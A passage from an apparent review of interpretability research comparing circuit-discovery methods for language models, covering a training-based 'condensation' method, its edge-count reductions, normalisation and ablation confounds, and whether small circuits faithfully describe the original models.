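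The perplexity check prevents performance from collapsing, but some is still lost. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that the method never used, median perplexity rose by 9%, and perplexity rose by about 70% in the worst case. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by five to seven percentage points.

Senthil Kumar ran the method three times on each pairing of four tasks with eight models of up to 4 billion parameters, for 96 runs in total. For each run, the middle columns below compare the method's circuit with the smallest one that any search found without changing the weights, where both circuits recover 90% of full accuracy.

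| Task | Median reduction in edges | Runs with a smaller circuit | Reduction when one search is run before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 14.2× | 24 of 24 | 16× |
| Induction | 8.7× | 24 of 24 | 8× |
| Agreement | 3.8× | 21 of 24 | 4× |
| Docstring | 1.7× | 19 of 24 | 2× |
| All | 5.2× | 88 of 96 | |

The paper's headline figure, an average 8.1-fold reduction, uses a different accuracy rule and compares only with EAP-IG. The 5.2 figure is more demanding because it compares with the best alternative in each case.

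On the docstring task, accuracy usually stayed perfect until the perplexity check, which limits how much ability the model can lose, stopped the pruning. Those circuits may therefore be much larger than the task requires.

The same loop without training returned larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations of task and model, by an average factor of 7.4. Training the adapter without cutting edges did not concentrate the behaviour either, so the reduction requires both training and cutting. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task, followed by an EAP-IG search, gave circuits about half the size of those in the original model. A circuit size measured before fine-tuning may therefore be wrong afterwards, even if the fine-tuning wasn't meant to change it.

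### When a difference in size is evidence about the models

If two models go through the same search, with the same unit, ablation and target, a difference in circuit size is evidence that the models themselves differ. The last column of the table above is the most direct example. Senthil Kumar condensed one behaviour, then ran an ordinary search on the original and the adapted model, with the weights fixed in both. The condensed behaviour's circuit had 2 to 16 times fewer edges in the adapted model, while the median for every other behaviour didn't change. If the search found smaller circuits in any adapted model, the circuits for the other behaviours should have shrunk too.

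But the same settings can favour one model. A transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before each block. When a search removes most of the nodes, the activations shrink, and the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. If they shrink to a tenth of their normal size, a surviving signal comes out about ten times stronger, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Drori found that fixing the scale at the full model's value made circuits much larger for the same loss. Zhang limited the amplification in every model because, without the limit, circuits in the dense model lost far more fidelity than those in the sparsest ones, which would have made the pruned models look simpler than they were.

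Circuits found with the same penalty can also perform differently, so Zhang trimmed every model's circuit to the same level of performance before comparing sizes. For the class "American alligator", trimming cut the dense model's circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%, a larger change than the difference between the dense and pruned models. Zhang also included a dense model retrained in the same way but without pruning, and its circuits had grown slightly.

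Condensation has a similar problem across model families. It kept a median of three edges for the docstring task in Gemma-3-1B and 1,877 in Qwen3-0.6B. Some of this gap may come from the perplexity check. The check rarely stopped the pruning in Gemma models, because their perplexity on the 320 prompts improved during training, but it rejected 15–20% of proposed cuts in the other families.

Training runs also differ by chance. Sheng and Fu trained three models at each level of sparsity, so they can compare the effect of sparsity with the variation between runs, which isn't possible with only one sparse model and one dense model.

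### Whether the small circuit describes the original model

Condensation trains the model to need fewer edges, so the final edge count describes the trained model and can't be used to estimate how many edges the original model used. A variant that trained the gates and the adapter together found a five-edge circuit for the two-names task in GPT-2 small, where the standard method kept 58, so 58 was not a lower limit. However, the variant failed to find any acceptable circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations.

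Senthil Kumar gives several kinds of evidence that condensed circuits still reflect the original model. The condensed edges already ranked highly in the original model, where an ordinary circuit contained a median of 100% of them, compared with 8% for random edges. The condensed circuits also gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts, though training was designed to produce this agreement. They predicted the original model's mistakes better than ordinary circuits cut to the same size. But full-size ordinary circuits usually predicted those mistakes better still, so the extra edges carried information about the original model that condensation had lost.

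On the two-names task, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified, but it omits the previous-word heads and three of the eight backups. In one test, Senthil Kumar altered the signal that later heads use to determine which name to avoid. The answer changed as the published account predicts in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for an ordinary circuit of equal accuracy, and 64.5% for the unmodified model. The condensed circuit therefore follows the published mechanism more closely than GPT-2 does, probably because condensation removed other routes that partly restore the original answer. The condensed circuit is useful as an account of the main route, but it leaves out GPT-2's redundancy.

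In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models to use fewer attention connections. They found that the important heads and connections only partly overlapped with those in the original dense model, though more than expected by chance. They conclude that training reorganised the computation, as they intended.

A circuit can misdescribe a model that was sparse from the start, even though there is no earlier model to misdescribe. Drori searched for a circuit that would perform a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

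In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the search used only prompts where the names had opposite genders. A circuit that reads the second name and picks the opposite pronoun works equally well on those prompts. Many of the 77 successful runs found that circuit, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut.

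Drori used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation Gao and colleagues used, but suspects that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would also have increased the pronoun circuit to about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training, and proposes remeasuring the gap between sparse and dense models with a search method that prevents such shortcuts.
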